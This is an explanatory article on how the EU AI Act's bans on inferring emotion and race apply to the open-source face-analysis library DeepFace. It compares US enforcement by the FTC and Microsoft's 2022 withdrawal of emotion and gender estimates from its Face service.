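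Estimating age or gender is probably not high-risk in itself under the Act, though it can be part of a high-risk system, such as one that selects job applicants. The Act lists biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected" attributes as a high-risk use, and EU law protects people from discrimination by age and sex. But the guidelines tie this entry to the types of sensitive data listed in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and those types do not include age or sex.

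It is still biometric categorisation, so under Article 50 an organisation that uses such a system must tell the people exposed to it. The same duty covers the permitted uses of emotion recognition. As the law firm COBALT points out, the delay doesn't affect this duty, which has applied since 2 August 2026.

| DeepFace's estimate | Employees, applicants and students | Customers in a shop | People in an existing image dataset |
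|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | banned, except for medical or safety reasons | allowed with notice, high-risk duties from December 2027 | not banned unless used to assess workers or students |
| Race | banned | banned | allowed if the dataset is lawful |
| Age and gender | not banned, but high-risk in hiring | allowed with notice | not banned |

The table covers only the AI Act. The GDPR and discrimination law also apply, and either can forbid a use that the Act allows.

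### Would the bans survive a perfect tool?

*Recital 44* in the Act's preamble justifies the emotion ban by citing "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. It also cites the intrusiveness of these systems and the power that employers and schools have over the people they would monitor.

Better software could resolve only the first objection. If a program could reliably detect that an employee was afraid of a manager or resented a pay cut, the employer would gain more power over that employee and invade their privacy further. Article 5(1)(f) also sets no accuracy threshold, so using a perfect tool for this in an office would be just as illegal as using DeepFace.

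Critics ask why the EU's ban on emotion recognition is so narrow if the science is so weak. Caso (2025), in *In the name of security (against science)*, calls this a reversal of the precautionary principle. One defence of the narrow ban is that shoppers can walk away from a camera more easily than employees can, but travellers at a border have even less choice than most employees. Marda and Jakubowska, of the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and EDRi, object to emotion recognition at borders on both scientific and human-rights grounds. Unequal power and doubts about accuracy would together justify a wider ban than the EU adopted.

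The race ban depends much less on accuracy. The guidelines justify it on the grounds of human dignity, privacy and the risk of discrimination, such as a business refusing to serve someone because its software assigned them to a certain race. Correct labels would make such discrimination easier. The ban also covers systems that merely claim to detect race or religion, so it applies even if the seller admits that the product doesn't work.

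### Three uses of DeepFace

The dataset exception fits well when a researcher audits an image dataset to find out which groups the images show, as Dominguez-Catena and colleagues did with LAION-5B. The Act also excludes systems built solely for scientific research, but DeepFace has commercial users too, so the dataset exception is safer to rely on.

Whether the researcher acquired the photographs lawfully is harder to determine. A picture on a public website is still personal data if the person can be identified, and the GDPR treats data about race as sensitive. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council added Article 4a to the AI Act, which lets organisations process sensitive data to find and correct bias in AI systems they supply or use. They must show that synthetic or anonymous data would not be sufficient, restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete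 it afterwards. DeepFace can run on the researcher's own computer, which makes it easier to delete the data and keep it from other parties than with an online language model. But a university that audits somebody else's dataset may not count as a supplier or user of the AI system, and would then need to rely on the GDPR's rules for research.

Most legal limits on inferring traits from faces don't apply to audits of AI-generated faces, because these faces don't belong to real people and so have no race to infer in the legal sense. Being exempt from the limits doesn't make the labels more accurate, whether the faces are real or generated.

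An employer who scores video interviews with DeepFace's emotion model breaks the law. The guidelines explicitly apply the ban to recruitment, and the article has no exception for applicants who consent or for employers who let a person make the final decision. Counting smiles is also banned if the employer treats them as a sign of enthusiasm. Adding DeepFace's race labels would break the second ban. Software that scored only a transcript of the answers would avoid both bans, but it would still be high-risk because it evaluates job applicants.

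In the third case, a shop may count its customers by age and sex if it tells them and follows data protection law. DeepFace's `analyze` function estimates emotion, age, gender and race unless the user asks for fewer. With that default, the shop would infer every customer's race, which Article 5(1)(g) bans, even if the shop never looked at that column. DeepFace would probably also estimate the emotions of staff caught on camera. The shop should request only age and gender.

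A shop can legally use DeepFace to count its male and female customers and still get badly wrong numbers, because DeepFace often labels women as men. The shop doesn't have to mention these errors in the notice on its door.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

National authorities enforce the bans and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone can complain to them. They have had these powers since 2 August 2025, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, about a year after the bans took effect no authority had announced a case. No later case on emotion or race inference seems to have become public by early December 2026, though authorities can investigate for a long time before announcing a case.

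On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to inspect AI models and fine their providers up to 3% of turnover, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. These powers cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, so they don't apply to an employer who runs DeepFace.

The EU can amend its list of banned AI systems. Since 2 December 2026, the list has included systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. That amendment did not change the bans on inferring emotions and race.

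### The American case against IntelliVision

The United States has no federal law like Article 5. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead uses its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices, often by checking what a company tells its customers.

In December 2024 the FTC acted against IntelliVision, a California company whose face-recognition software is used in home security systems. IntelliVision had advertised the software as free of gender and racial bias and trained on millions of faces. According to the FTC, the training images showed only about 100,000 people, and the company had created variants of those images. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision lacked evidence for its claims that the software was unbiased and that a photo or video couldn't fool it.

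Under the settlement, which became final in January 2025, IntelliVision may not misrepresent how accurate its software is or how well it works for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones. The company can still sell the software, but it must have reliable test results before making claims about either.

The FTC's IntelliVision case concerned identity, but the same reasoning would apply to a company that built a product on DeepFace and advertised its race labels as unbiased. If the company honestly said that the labels were wrong a third of the time, the FTC would have no reason to object on that basis. In the EU, selling the product to sort shoppers by race would be illegal even if the advertising were honest.

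The FTC can also act against harmful uses. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance, after the chain's system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. But the FTC has to bring such cases one company at a time, whereas the EU's bans apply to everyone in advance.

### Microsoft's withdrawal and the open library

In June 2022, before the AI Act existed, Microsoft announced that its Face service would stop estimating emotion, gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and make-up. It closed these features to new customers immediately and let existing customers use them until 30 June 2023.

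Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that experts don't agree on what "emotions" are, that inferences about them may not carry over between regions and groups of people, and that such inferences raise privacy concerns. Microsoft also warned that customers could use the estimates to stereotype people, discriminate against them or deny them services. As with the EU's emotion ban, only some of these reasons depend on accuracy. Microsoft withdrew its gender classifier even though it had fixed most of the classifier's errors on darker-skinned women by 2018.

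Microsoft kept an exception for accessibility, so its app Seeing AI, which describes the surroundings to blind people, could go on using the estimates. The Face service also continued to report technical details such as blur, head position and whether a person wears glasses.

Microsoft could turn a feature off for everybody because customers sent their photographs to its servers. Serengil has no such control over DeepFace. He could delete the emotion model from the next version, but older versions would keep working on computers that already have the files, and other people have posted copies of the weights online. DeepFace's licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code for any purpose. Nobody has to register, so Serengil can't tell which users are researchers and which are employers.

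Commercial suppliers have more duties under the AI Act. According to the European Commission, a company that offers a general-purpose system able to recognise emotions should forbid the banned uses in its terms and act if it learns that a customer is breaking them. The bans also cover free software, but a supplier's duties apply only to software supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", which may not include a library that a developer gives away. An employer that uses the software for a banned purpose is responsible in either case, because the bans also apply to users. Enforcing them for DeepFace therefore depends mostly on finding out what individual organisations do with it on their own computers.
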